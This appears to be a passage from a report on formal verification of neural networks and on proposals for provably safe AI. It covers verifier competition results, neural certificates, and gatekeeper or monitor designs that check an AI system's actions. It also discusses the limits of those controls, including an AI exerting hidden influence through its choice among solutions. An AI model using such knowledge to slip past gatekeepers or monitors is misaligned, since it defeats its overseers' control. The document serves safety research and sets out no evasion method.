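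A better verifier would hardly improve the results at 8/255, because only 1.3% of the images are unresolved. The verifier matters more at 2/255. The wide network is more accurate than the narrow one and may be robust on more images, but α,β-CROWN proved it robust on fewer. A developer who needs proofs might therefore choose the less accurate network. Kaulen argues that verification time is becoming a bottleneck for certified training, since better training has limited practical value if no tool can prove the guarantees in a reasonable time.

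Certified training also requires developers to write the specification before training and to calculate bounds throughout it. This is practical for small changes in pixel values. Ladner and Althoff found some encouraging evidence for language models when they retrained one stand-in for a GPT-2 layer and cut its error bound by about 90%. But nobody has shown that a full language model could keep its abilities under this kind of training.

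### Neural certificates

Reachability tools follow a set of states through every control step. A *certificate* makes this unnecessary. It is a function of the state whose behaviour over a single step implies that the system stays safe or stable at all later times. In a neural certificate, this function is a trained network.

Let f(x) be the state one control step after x, with the controller's action included. A *Lyapunov function* V is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else, somewhat like the energy of a pendulum that comes to rest. Suppose that

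V(f(x)) < V(x)

for every state x other than the target in the region where V(x) < c. A system that starts in this region can never leave it, because V would have to rise. If V and f are continuous and the region is bounded, with its edge included in the condition, the system also approaches the target.

A *barrier function* B proves safety without requiring the system to settle. It has to meet three conditions:

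- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f(x)) ≤ 0.

The system starts with B at or below zero, and each step keeps it there, so it never reaches an unsafe state. This is a proof by induction, so it holds for any number of steps. The verifier has to check only one step, but for every state in the region.

The earlier example with one state variable illustrates the saving. Each control period changes x to x + u, where u = −0.5x, so the true new state is 0.5x. Let V(x) = |x|, and suppose that a tool bounds x and u separately. On a piece from x = a to x = b, both positive, its upper bound on the new state is b − 0.5a. If b is less than 1.5a, this bound is below a, which proves that V falls. Sixteen such pieces cover the range from 0.001 to 0.5, and another 16 cover the negative side. One more piece covers the centre, where the tool's bounds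 keep the next state within 0.0015 of zero.

These 33 pieces are enough to prove that the system eventually comes within 0.0015 of zero and stays there. When the same crude method followed the states step by step, it needed about 58 pieces to keep each piece reasonably narrow for ten steps, and more than 3,300 for twenty. The certificate avoids this growth because error doesn't carry over from one step to the next.

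This approach could help with problems like CartPole, whose 500 steps are too many for most reachability tools. Suppose a function V is proportional to the squared distance from balance, and a verifier proves that V falls by at least 2.3% in every step. After 400 steps, or eight seconds, V would be more than 10,000 times smaller and the distance more than 100 times smaller, which is the reduction from 0.1 to 0.001 that the benchmark requires. The verifier would need to analyze only one step, but someone would first have to find such a function.

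### What the certificate benchmarks show

VNN-COMP includes two benchmarks of this kind. In both, the proposers combine the controller, the certificate and the system's dynamics into one network, so that open-loop verifiers can check the conditions.

The first, cersyve, covers control tasks with two to six state variables and uses networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The specification requires that every state the certificate accepts satisfies the safety constraint and leads to another accepted state. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each solved all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. For each task, the proposers supply one certificate from initial training and one fine-tuned version, so the even split probably means that fine-tuning repaired the faulty certificates. SuperSimple found all six counterexamples but proved nothing, which suggests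 that these proofs require splitting even for such small networks.

LSNC-ReLU is harder, although its single network has only 275 parameters and six inputs. The benchmark concerns a Lyapunov function V for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, and each specification covers a ring of states where c₁ < V(x) < c₂. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12. No other tool proved any of the specifications. By contrast, SuperSimple proved nearly every true specification for malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters.

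A network this small can be hard to verify because the specification covers a large part of its input space. A robustness specification usually covers a small region around one image, where most neurons may be stable. Across a large range of positions, angles and speeds, many more neurons can change sign. The margin also disappears near the target, where V is close to zero and can fall only slightly. In the one-variable example, each piece has to shrink in proportion to its distance from zero, so covering everything up to zero would take infinitely many pieces. The rings in LSNC-ReLU avoid this problem by leaving out the area immediately around the target.

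The number of pieces also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In results from the Clip-and-Verify paper, as listed in Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP*, α,β-CROWN's basic method examined 142 million cases for 40 specifications of a related benchmark with six inputs. If this is the total, each specification took an average of about 3.6 million cases, roughly the number of cells in a grid with 12 divisions along each of six axes. If it is the average per specification, the equivalent grid has about 23 divisions along each axis. Both grids are coarse, but they have millions of cells because they have six axes.

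The same method needed only 4.4 million cases for 194 specifications on networks for computer systems, according to Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on nn4sys VNN-COMP*. The largest of those networks has 37 million parameters.

Clipping cut the number of cases on this set 27-fold. The α,β-CROWN team states in Kaulen and colleagues that clipping can more than halve the running time on neural Lyapunov functions, but here it cut the running time by about a quarter. Even a 27-fold reduction in cases would not offset much growth in the state dimension, because with 12 divisions per axis, each additional state variable multiplies the number of cells by 12. At the same resolution, a system with 12 state variables, such as the full quadrotor in the AINNCS category, would require about 13 trillion cases per specification. The true number could be lower because branch and bound doesn't have to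 split every region equally finely, but the certificate benchmarks go no higher than six dimensions.

A failed certificate check doesn't show that the controller is unsafe, because the certificate itself may be wrong. Developers may have to retrain the certificate and check it several times. A successful proof also covers only the dynamics built into the network. In LSNC-ReLU, a small ReLU network approximates the quadrotor's equations of motion. A guarantee about the real equations would also require a bound on the approximation error, and even a small error could matter near the target, where V can decrease only slightly.

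### Verifying parts of a network separately

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* divides a proof between components. To verify a network in two parts, a tool chooses a set A of values at a middle layer. It proves that every input in X leads to a value in A, and that every value in A leads to an output in Y. Duong, Shriver and colleagues, who include NeuralSAT's developers, apply this idea in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025).

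Verifying parts separately can greatly reduce the number of cases to check. If two parts take a million cases each, verifying them separately takes two million. Verifying them together could take a trillion if every case in the first part can occur with every case in the second. A tool also needs less memory when it handles one part at a time.

Finding a suitable set A is difficult. In the two-neuron example, let a₁ and a₂ be the neurons' outputs, so that y = a₁ + a₂. It is easy to prove that each lies between 0 and 2, but this allows y to be 4. The condition a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2.5 would be enough, but proving it is the original problem, so dividing the network here gains nothing. In a larger network, A may have to describe thousands of values and how they depend on each other. Ladner and Althoff ran into this problem with GPT-2, where the set they assumed at layer 6 was about five times too small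 to contain everything the previous layer could produce.

Ordinary software is easier to divide because programmers write each function for a purpose they can state. Matthew Daggitt notes in slides for the Topos Institute (2025) that neural networks have no subcomponents with this kind of meaning. No engineer assigned a task to layer 6 of GPT-2, so a tool has to discover a useful condition for it.

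### Verifying parts of a system separately

A whole system is easier to divide than a network is because engineers know what each component is for. Daggitt's slides split the proof into three parts, which a simple braking controller can illustrate.

1. **The environment proof** shows that any controller with a certain property keeps the system safe. Suppose a car travels at no more than 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and its controller acts every 0.1 seconds. The property is that the controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared or more whenever the gap is below 50 metres. The car may travel 2 metres before the controller reacts, and it then stops within 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres, which leaves 8 metres to spare.
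2. **The embedding proof** connects physical quantities to the numbers that the network handles. If the network receives the gap divided by 100, for example, a gap below 50 metres corresponds to an input below 0.5.
3. **The network proof** shows that for all such inputs, the output commands enough braking.

The network proof covers a single pass through the network with two inputs, while the environment proof covers the whole journey and does not use the network's weights. In the slides, Daggitt assigns the environment proof to interactive theorem provers, in which people write proofs for a computer to check. According to the slides, networks are too large for the network proof to be feasible in such a program, so it requires a specialised verifier.

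The LinearizeNN benchmark in VNN-COMP comes from a similar decomposition. Its controller steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. A set of linear formulas, each with a margin of error, approximates the controller, and verifiers must prove that the network stays within those margins. A closed-loop analysis can then use the formulas instead of the network. In 2026, eight tools that attempt real proofs solved all 60 instances, proving 59 specifications and finding a counterexample to the other. The network has 203,000 parameters, far more than the controllers in the AINNCS category.

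Dividing a system also has drawbacks. The environment proof may require more of the network than safety does. For example, a controller that starts to brake gently at 80 metres could be safe and still violate the condition at 50 metres. Engineers also have to find a condition that is true of the network and sufficient for safety, which Daggitt's approach doesn't do automatically.

The embedding is especially difficult for cameras, because no simple formula gives every image a camera could record at a given distance. LinearizeNN replaces the camera with a second network that generates an image from the aircraft's position and two other numbers. The verifier then has to handle only four inputs, but the proof covers only the images this network can generate.

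### Verifiers and proofs written by AI

Vibecheck is an AI-written verifier, for which Wehbe and Bak mostly used Claude Opus 4.8. It scored 2,278.6 points in the main track of the 2026 VNN-COMP, close behind α,β-CROWN (2,344.0) and well ahead of PyRAT (1,813.6). None of the other 12 tool descriptions in Ladner and colleagues mentions AI authorship, although some teams may have used AI for parts of their code.

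Vibecheck's success is strong evidence that AI can make advanced verification methods much easier to implement. On LSNC-ReLU, it matched α,β-CROWN, and no other tool came close. But its human developers' expertise probably mattered too, since Bak had already worked on nnenum for years and helps run the competition.

There is less evidence that AI has extended what verifiers can prove. Vibecheck combines mostly known methods, and its developers describe its branch-and-bound solver only as "maybe new". Vibecheck solved more instances than α,β-CROWN on just one main-track benchmark, TinyImageNet, by 178 to 177.

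AI can also write software together with proofs about it. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes an AI agent that produced 77,700 lines of security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for formal proof. A person supervised the agent but wrote none of the code. An automatic prover confirmed 49,280 conditions, and the supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than verification by hand. The proofs still missed several critical defects. A prover can establish only the properties someone has stated, so good specifications are still necessary even when proofs are cheaper.

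### Finding a proof and writing it down

A better search can find a proof sooner or find a shorter one, but it cannot find one shorter than the shortest that exists. For a neural network, even the shortest proof may be too long. Suppose the shortest branch-and-bound proof of some specification has 2⁶⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁸. Even if an AI system chose every split perfectly, the verifier would still have to bound all those cases. At a million cases per second, this would take more than 36,000 years.

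The length of the shortest proof depends on which steps of reasoning the proof may use. For example, n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that *resolution*, the rule on which conflict-driven solvers are based, needs exponentially many steps in n to prove this, while a method that can count needs far fewer. Similarly, ordinary branch and bound needed 59,049 cases for the ten independent copies of the two-neuron network, but a proof that could treat each copy separately needed only 30.

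AI researchers, human or artificial, might therefore discover forms of reasoning that make proofs about networks much shorter. But unless NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt, every method of proof that a computer can check efficiently leaves some true specifications without short proofs. The particular networks that engineers want to use could still have short proofs, especially if engineers design them that way.

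AI could help with that design work by proposing certificates, finding conditions that connect the parts of a system, or improving certified training so that networks lose less accuracy. A sound verifier can check each proposed certificate or condition, so mistakes in them would waste computing time without weakening the guarantee.

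## What do proposals for provably safe AI ask to be proved?

Most proposals for provably safe AI rely on proofs about the programs and plans that an advanced AI system produces, or about a smaller component that limits what the system can do, rather than on a proof about the system's own neural network. Current verifiers cannot handle a general-purpose language model, but they may be able to handle a program or a small controller.

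### Code that carries its own proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful computers run only *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a formal proof that it meets a stated specification. The proposal relies on the fact that an AI system, however intelligent, cannot do what is provably impossible. George Necula introduced proof-carrying code in the 1990s for modest properties, such as a program never treating text as a number.

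In their plan, AI systems discover useful algorithms and then write them as proof-carrying code. A worldwide industry standard would require powerful hardware to run only programs with valid proofs. People would write the specifications with help from AI. AI systems could write the code and the proofs, but not the program that checks the proofs.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect the deployed systems "will generally not be neural networks", because language models look too messy inside to verify. Neural networks would learn how to do a task, and ordinary code would then carry it out. A language model could write this code directly, or a second AI system could study a trained network and extract its algorithm. Extraction is much less developed. Researchers have explained toy networks well enough to prove properties of them, but they have not done this for a whole language model.

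The same principle could govern physical devices through what Tegmark and Omohundro call *provable contracts*, in which secure hardware checks an action against a specification before the device carries it out. A DNA synthesiser, for example, would make a sequence only if it came with a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro would protect nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, then the processors that run advanced AI and the factories that make them. Some specifications are fairly easy to write, such as "nobody can log in without valid credentials", and the two researchers leave harder ones, such as "don't drive humanity extinct", for later.

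They also argue that this is the only way to guarantee control. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a theory has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough adversary may find it. But the theorem doesn't limit the proof's length, so a system could be safe even if its proof were too long for any computer to store.

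### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, group this proposal with several others under the name *guaranteed safe AI*. Their 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who had worked on Reluplex. A guaranteed safe AI system, in their definition, has a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

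- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. It should cover every future effect that matters to safety, if possible by over-approximation.
- The *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. Ideally, society would decide this collectively.
- The *verifier* provides a proof, a limit on the probability of failure, or a comparable assurance that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

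The world model is needed because most safety requirements concern outcomes, such as two aircraft staying apart, and not just a network's output. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that such a model may be easier to understand than the AI system that acts in it, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a good strategy.

Modelling people is harder. One suggestion is to allow a set of possible behaviours for each person and require the verifier to cover all of them. The original VerticalCAS specification treats the pilot this way.

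Each of the three components is graded by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Each has its own scale, so the same number means different things for different components.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
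| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, which people can test against their own models | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI system | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logical formulas that use neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
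| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI, all audited by people | The same search, also using internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Probabilistic method that would cover every input given unlimited time |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, but searching the likeliest failures first |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
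| 9 | – | – | Sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Their definition is looser because it also accepts methods that become exact only with unlimited computing power. Such a method may still be far from the right answer when someone must decide whether to deploy the system.

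The best competition tools already do well on the verifier scale, because a sound network verifier reaches level 9 whenever it proves a specification. The specifications and world models used in competitions are much more modest. The specifications are hand-written and cover limited properties, which corresponds to level 3. Most VNN-COMP instances involve no world model, and the AINNCS category uses a few equations for each plant.

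### The original plan for a gatekeeper

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the original plan for a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI system operate only within agreed limits. Frontier AI models, the most capable available, would help to build it in three ways:

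1. Some would help experts write a world model and specifications. People would review every change.
2. Others would search for proofs, which a simple and formally verified program would check.
3. A training process would turn a frontier model into a network that is easier to verify, for example by removing some of its weights or training a smaller network to imitate it.

The resulting system could be deployed only with a proof that, for every set of starting conditions C in a set I,

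P(the system behaves unsafely, starting from C) ≤ p.

In one of Dalrymple's examples, the proof would have to show that the probability of the AI system harming someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing is below one in 10,000. Ordinary testing estimates this probability for a sample of conditions, whereas the proof would have to cover all of them.

The plan connects to the competitions through the forms of proof that the checker might accept. Dalrymple lists several, including branch-and-bound proofs, proofs based on bound propagation, and barrier functions.

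### Three possible objects of proof

These proposals differ most in what the verifier has to examine.

A proof could be about the weights of the advanced system itself. The definition of guaranteed safe AI allows this, and the original ARIA plan comes closest to requiring it, because the deployed network would be derived from a frontier model. The difficulty of the proof would then depend on how much smaller and simpler training could make that network. Tegmark and Omohundro try to avoid such proofs altogether.

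A second option is to examine what the AI system produces. The verifier then doesn't need to trust the system or have access to its weights. In one example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a language model translates a program from C to Rust and has to supply a proof that the two versions do the same thing. Other examples include a DNA sequence with a proven limit on its risk and a geoengineering plan that provably stabilises the climate. The proof techniques may be similar, but the last two examples require world models of biology and climate, and nobody has yet built ones good enough for such proofs.

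The third option is to examine a small controller, or a gatekeeper that checks each action before it takes effect. The AI system behind it can be arbitrarily large and opaque. Tegmark and Omohundro's provable contracts work this way, as does the *black-box simplex architecture*, a design that Dalrymple discusses. Before each action, a verifier must confirm that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If it cannot confirm this in time, the backup takes over. The previous check already showed that the backup can recover from the current state, so safety follows by induction.

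In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed a gatekeeper called Scientist AI, which would offer a weaker kind of guarantee. It has no goals and estimates the probability that another AI system's proposed action would cause harm, blocking the action if the estimate is too high. The estimates should improve with more computation, which places this approach at about level 6 on the verifier scale. The gatekeeper would itself be a large neural network, so its developers would also need evidence that its estimates are accurate.

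### Why checking a proof can be much cheaper than finding one

All these designs rely on AI systems to find proofs, which is much harder than checking them. A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. If there are ten possible steps at each point, there are 10⁵⁰ candidate proofs with 50 steps, but verifying any one of them takes only 50 small checks.

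Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of Metamath, a system for formal mathematics. Its proof checker can be written in 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. People can inspect a program of that size, so they don't need to understand or trust the AI system that found the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect AI systems to speed up the search for proofs by proving a program's functions one at a time.

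Checking a proof saves less work if the proof is enormous, as branch-and-bound proofs about neural networks can be. The saving also depends on what the AI system supplies. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 revision of ARIA's plan, Ammann suggests that a neural certificate could show that a network keeps a power grid stable, and says that such certificates are far easier to check than to find. But whoever receives a certificate still has to prove that it meets its conditions throughout the region it covers, as in VNN-COMP's LSNC-ReLU benchmark. The check is quick and simple only if the AI system also supplies that proof.

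### A worked case: batteries on a power grid

Suppose an AI system designs a neural network to control large batteries on a power grid. When a power station fails, demand exceeds supply and the grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz in Britain, starts to fall. The batteries have to replace the missing power before the frequency falls too far.

The world model describes how the frequency responds. Let f be the difference from 50 hertz, w the lost supply as a share of total demand, and u the batteries' output as a share of demand. If the controller acts every 0.1 seconds and the batteries respond at once, a simple model with plausible figures is

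next f = f + 0.625(u − w).

The model also assumes that failures never remove more than 4% of supply, so w is between 0 and 0.04.

The specification is that f never falls below −0.5, which corresponds to 49.5 hertz, the lower legal limit in Britain. Following Dalrymple's example, the probability of violating it within a year must be below 10⁻⁴. (A full specification would also include an upper limit.)

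The proof has two parts, the first of which concerns the grid. Suppose the controller never draws power from the grid, and supplies at least 4% of demand whenever f is at or below −0.4. While f is above −0.4, it can fall by at most 0.625 × 0.04 = 0.025 in one step, so it cannot drop below −0.425. Once f is at or below −0.4, the batteries replace all the lost power and f stops falling. Therefore, if f starts above −0.4, it never goes below −0.425, however long the system runs.

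The second part requires the network's output to be at least 0.04 for every input with f between −0.5 and −0.4 and every permitted value of the other inputs. The output must also never be negative. These are ordinary VNN-COMP specifications, and a verifier could check them without any information about power grids.

Together, the two parts prove that the frequency stays within the limit as long as the world model is correct. To obtain the figure of 10⁻⁴, engineers also have to limit the probability that the model is wrong. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if that probability is at most ε at each step, a proven specification holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The battery controller takes about 315 million steps a year, so ε would have to be below about one in three trillion. If failures larger than 4% happen once every 20 years on average, the probability of one in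 any given year is about 5%, or 500 times the permitted level, so the engineers would have to extend the model to cover them.

A gatekeeper would make it unnecessary to verify the network. The backup controller could simply supply 4% of demand. Before each action, the gatekeeper would assume the largest permitted loss and check that

f + 0.625(u − 0.04) ≥ −0.5.

If f is −0.46 and the AI system proposes charging the batteries at 4% of demand (u = −0.04), the next value could be −0.51. The gatekeeper rejects this action, and the backup stops the fall. The check takes one line of arithmetic, even if the AI system has a trillion parameters.

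The check would be much harder on a real grid, which has thousands of changing quantities, and it would have to finish within a fraction of a second. The table compares each part of the case with the nearest competition problem.

| Part of the case | Content | Nearest competition problem |
|---|---|---|
| World model | How frequency responds; the size and probability of failures | Plant equations in AINNCS, which participants take as given |
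| Specification | Frequency limit and permitted probability of violation | Safety limits in AINNCS, without probabilities |
| Proof about the grid | Any controller with the stated properties is safe | None; competition tools usually analyse a particular controller |
| Proof about the network | The controller has those properties | VNN-COMP instances |
| Check before each action | The backup can still recover | AINNCS, for a short horizon and with a strict time limit |

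If the engineers could not find a simple condition linking the grid to the network, they would have to analyse both together over many steps, as the AINNCS tools do. VNN-COMP's ml4acopf benchmark includes networks for power grids, but its instances resemble only the proof about the network.

### How ARIA's programme changed

ARIA's original plan had a budget of £59 million and included power grids among its applications. Dalrymple wanted a working demonstration by the end of the programme in at least one field where full deployment could be worth billions of pounds. One strand of the programme would develop the modelling language and the proof checker, a second would train AI systems that could be verified, and a third would apply the results. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams were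 working on applications.

ARIA cancelled the second strand later that year, before awarding its main grant of £18 million. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier AI was improving faster than expected, so many of the necessary capabilities would probably arrive without special funding. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have selected none of the applicants.

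In 2026 ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The original plan had assumed that dangerous AI might not become openly available, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page says that progress had disproved this. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, also attributes the change to the declining likelihood of an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers, and says the programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient.

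The difficulty of verifying neural networks was not one of these reasons. But ARIA gave up the grant meant to produce a verified neural controller for a complex system, along with the follow-up funding that could have put one into use. That work would have directly tested whether the methods in the AINNCS category can scale.

The results ARIA highlights from the applications strand are preparatory. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test tools. The modelling language and proof checker are still in development, and the programme runs until the end of 2027.

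ARIA has since awarded £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects. They will test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, including code that runs on millions of Android devices. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices. Some of those systems would combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup, much like the gatekeeper in the battery example.

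Proofs about software have since advanced quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Anthropic did this work with a company called Theorem. Co-authors Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal had earlier used explanations of small transformers to prove limits on the models' accuracy. The new proofs are about ordinary programs, as Tegmark and Omohundro had recommended, and they specify limited security properties, corresponding to level 3 on the 2024 scale.

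## Does the competition record count for or against those proposals?

The record counts strongly against any plan to verify the weights of an advanced AI system. It counts much less against plans to verify programs or a small gatekeeper, because those proofs don't necessarily get harder as the AI system grows. These plans depend more on an accurate model of the world and a good definition of harm. Competitions give participants both, so the results are only weak evidence of how hard either is to produce.

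### Verified networks are small

Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a language model with a few billion parameters, small by today's standards, is far beyond what formal tools can usefully verify. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, adds that proofs are irrelevant if they treat a network's rounded numbers as exact.

The competition results support the point about size. On vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters, the best tool proves the specification for roughly three in five images, and its score did not improve between 2025 and 2026. The point about rounding is overstated for ordinary 32-bit networks, where Murray found wrong certificates only for extremely small changes to an image. It is stronger at the lower precision common in large models.

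Most of the proposals, however, do not involve verifying the large network. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) describes "vericoding", in which a neural network receives a specification and writes a program that a proof checker can confirm. Vericoding succeeds on 82% of problems in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, three languages in which programmers can write machine-checked proofs. For such plans, progress in AI theorem proving matters more than progress in VNN-COMP, and progress in theorem proving has been much faster.

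Hatfield-Dodds likes verified software but doubts that it will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who can usually program a method for steering a rocket, but not the image processing they use to recognise their own mother. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger share of their knowledge into code. If some valuable knowledge stays in the networks, companies will probably keep deploying them, and proofs about programs will not cover the networks' risks.

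### Small controllers are hard to verify too

A system that avoids verifying the large network may still have to predict what an action will do, and the closed-loop results show that this can be difficult. No controller in the AINNCS category has more than a thousand neurons, yet two of the 23 instances remain unsolved. The largest system with a proof has 12 state variables, and a model of a city or an economy would need far more. If a verifier had to divide each variable's range into 12 parts, a model with 100 variables would have about 10¹⁰⁸ cells.

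Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that guarantees can be useful even if they cover only short periods. In the black-box simplex architecture, the verifier can check as few as two time steps ahead, which leaves little time for errors to accumulate. If the computed set of possible states widens by 10% per step, it is 1.21 times as wide after two steps and 117 times as wide after 50.

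Someone must still prove that the backup controller works from every state in which it might take over, possibly over a long horizon. Engineers can design a simple controller with this proof in mind and complete it before deployment. A barrier function or similar certificate could provide the proof, but VNN-COMP's certificate benchmarks have at most six dimensions.

Ammann also argues that a world model can leave out a lot. For example, it can establish that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. In another of Ammann's examples, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that modeled the bat's soft rubber as three extra springs. The simulation was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people, but it has no certified limit on its error. The example shows that a simple model can be useful, which is a weaker property than soundness.

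People are the hardest part of any such model. Ammann accepts that the approach suits well-understood domains, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Yet it is meant for AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of that.

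Ammann's defence against hidden influence is to require the AI system to prove both that its solution is correct and that no other solution is. The system can then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit of information. Sorting a list of different numbers meets this condition because there is only one right order. A railway timetabling problem usually has more than one acceptable solution, and if it has 1,024, the choice among them can carry ten bits. Engineers could ask for the cheapest timetable and add a rule for ties, but proving that no cheaper one exists may be much harder than proving that one timetable is safe.

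The commenter anticipated this restriction and asked what fraction of economically valuable work would meet it. The competitions provide no evidence on that question, though the answer largely determines how much of the proposals' original aim is still achievable.

### A proof covers the model, and the model may be wrong

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols, not physical systems. His main example is the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars. Engineers used formal methods to show that the lander's software would not fail because of certain internal faults. They proved nothing about the landing or about what would happen if a transistor broke. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed. Software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only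 from about 50% to 40%.

Dickson considers biology far harder. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesisers that require a proof of safety, but he says that predicting precisely how a new virus affects a person would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one minimal cell's life, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation would also be missing. Google's map of a millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at the same resolution would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

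Ammann answers that safety does not require such precision. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could check whether any pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells would let the virus in. With 30 viral proteins and 3,000 human ones, that makes 90,000 pairs, each confined to a tiny patch of membrane. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, but wrongly rejecting a harmless sequence doesn't endanger anyone.

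This is a good answer to the claim that only a full simulation would be enough. It is less convincing as a guarantee against harmful DNA. Dickson points out that a test of viral entry would miss a sequence that could do harm if someone inserted it directly into a cell. The test would also miss a virus that destroys crops. Each of the 90,000 checks would need a sound method for predicting how proteins interact, and Ammann acknowledges that the wider plan is beyond current capabilities.

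The competitions show that the result of a proof can depend on how the system is modelled. When immrax treated the controller as responding continuously, the verdict changed on the single pendulum but not on cruise control, where the specification leaves a wide margin. A wide margin therefore gives some protection against modelling errors, although engineers still have to know how large those errors might be.

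A sound model must include every error that could occur, which makes the proof harder. The benchmarks in the report by Sasaki and colleagues include few such errors. In the unicycle problem, an unknown disturbance changes the vehicle's acceleration by at most 0.0001. In the cruise-control problem, the car in front always brakes with the same command, whereas a real driver might brake harder. Wider ranges of disturbance and braking would enlarge the reachable set at every step. So allowing a world model to be coarse as long as it is sound, as the reply proposes, shifts some of the difficulty back to the verifier.

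Learning the model from data might reduce the work of building it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents can learn models with a measurable error and refine them as they act. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) objects that someone must then check the learned model against reality, so the work shifts from building the model to checking it. An error measured in familiar conditions may also be a poor estimate of the error in unfamiliar ones, which a powerful AI system could well create.

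Dickson is unfair to the proposals when he says that their advocates mostly expect proofs of a 0% failure rate. Martinez Suñe replied that the specification may itself allow some probability of harm, and the definition given by Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly includes limits on probability. But engineers would still have to estimate the probability that the model is wrong. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that this probability is below one in 10,000 per year, they would need about 30,000 system-years without a failure. They would therefore have to rely partly on physical theory and on separate tests of components, as they already do for aircraft.

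Ammann also proposes a monitor that compares the real system with the model's predictions and hands control to the backup when the two differ. This is sensible because the guarantee holds only while the model is accurate, but the monitor must detect a discrepancy before it causes harm.

Dickson also argues that the buyer of a DNA synthesiser cannot easily tell whether its circuits are the ones in the proof, or whether someone has added a back door. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. Those could link a proof to a particular machine, but the buyer would then have to trust the hardware's manufacturer or inspect its work.

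### Harm is hard to define

A competition specification fits in a few lines because it concerns a handful of numbers, such as an altitude or a score. "Causes no harm" has no comparable formula. Dickson gives the example of a genuine photograph that misleads people when presented out of context. Whether a chatbot's answer counts as misinformation may depend on where its recipient posts it, which is not known at the time of verification.

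Similar problems arise even for software. A programmer can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, but it is harder to prove that its messages never trigger an unknown fault in somebody else's database, because the proof would need a model of every database the program might contact.

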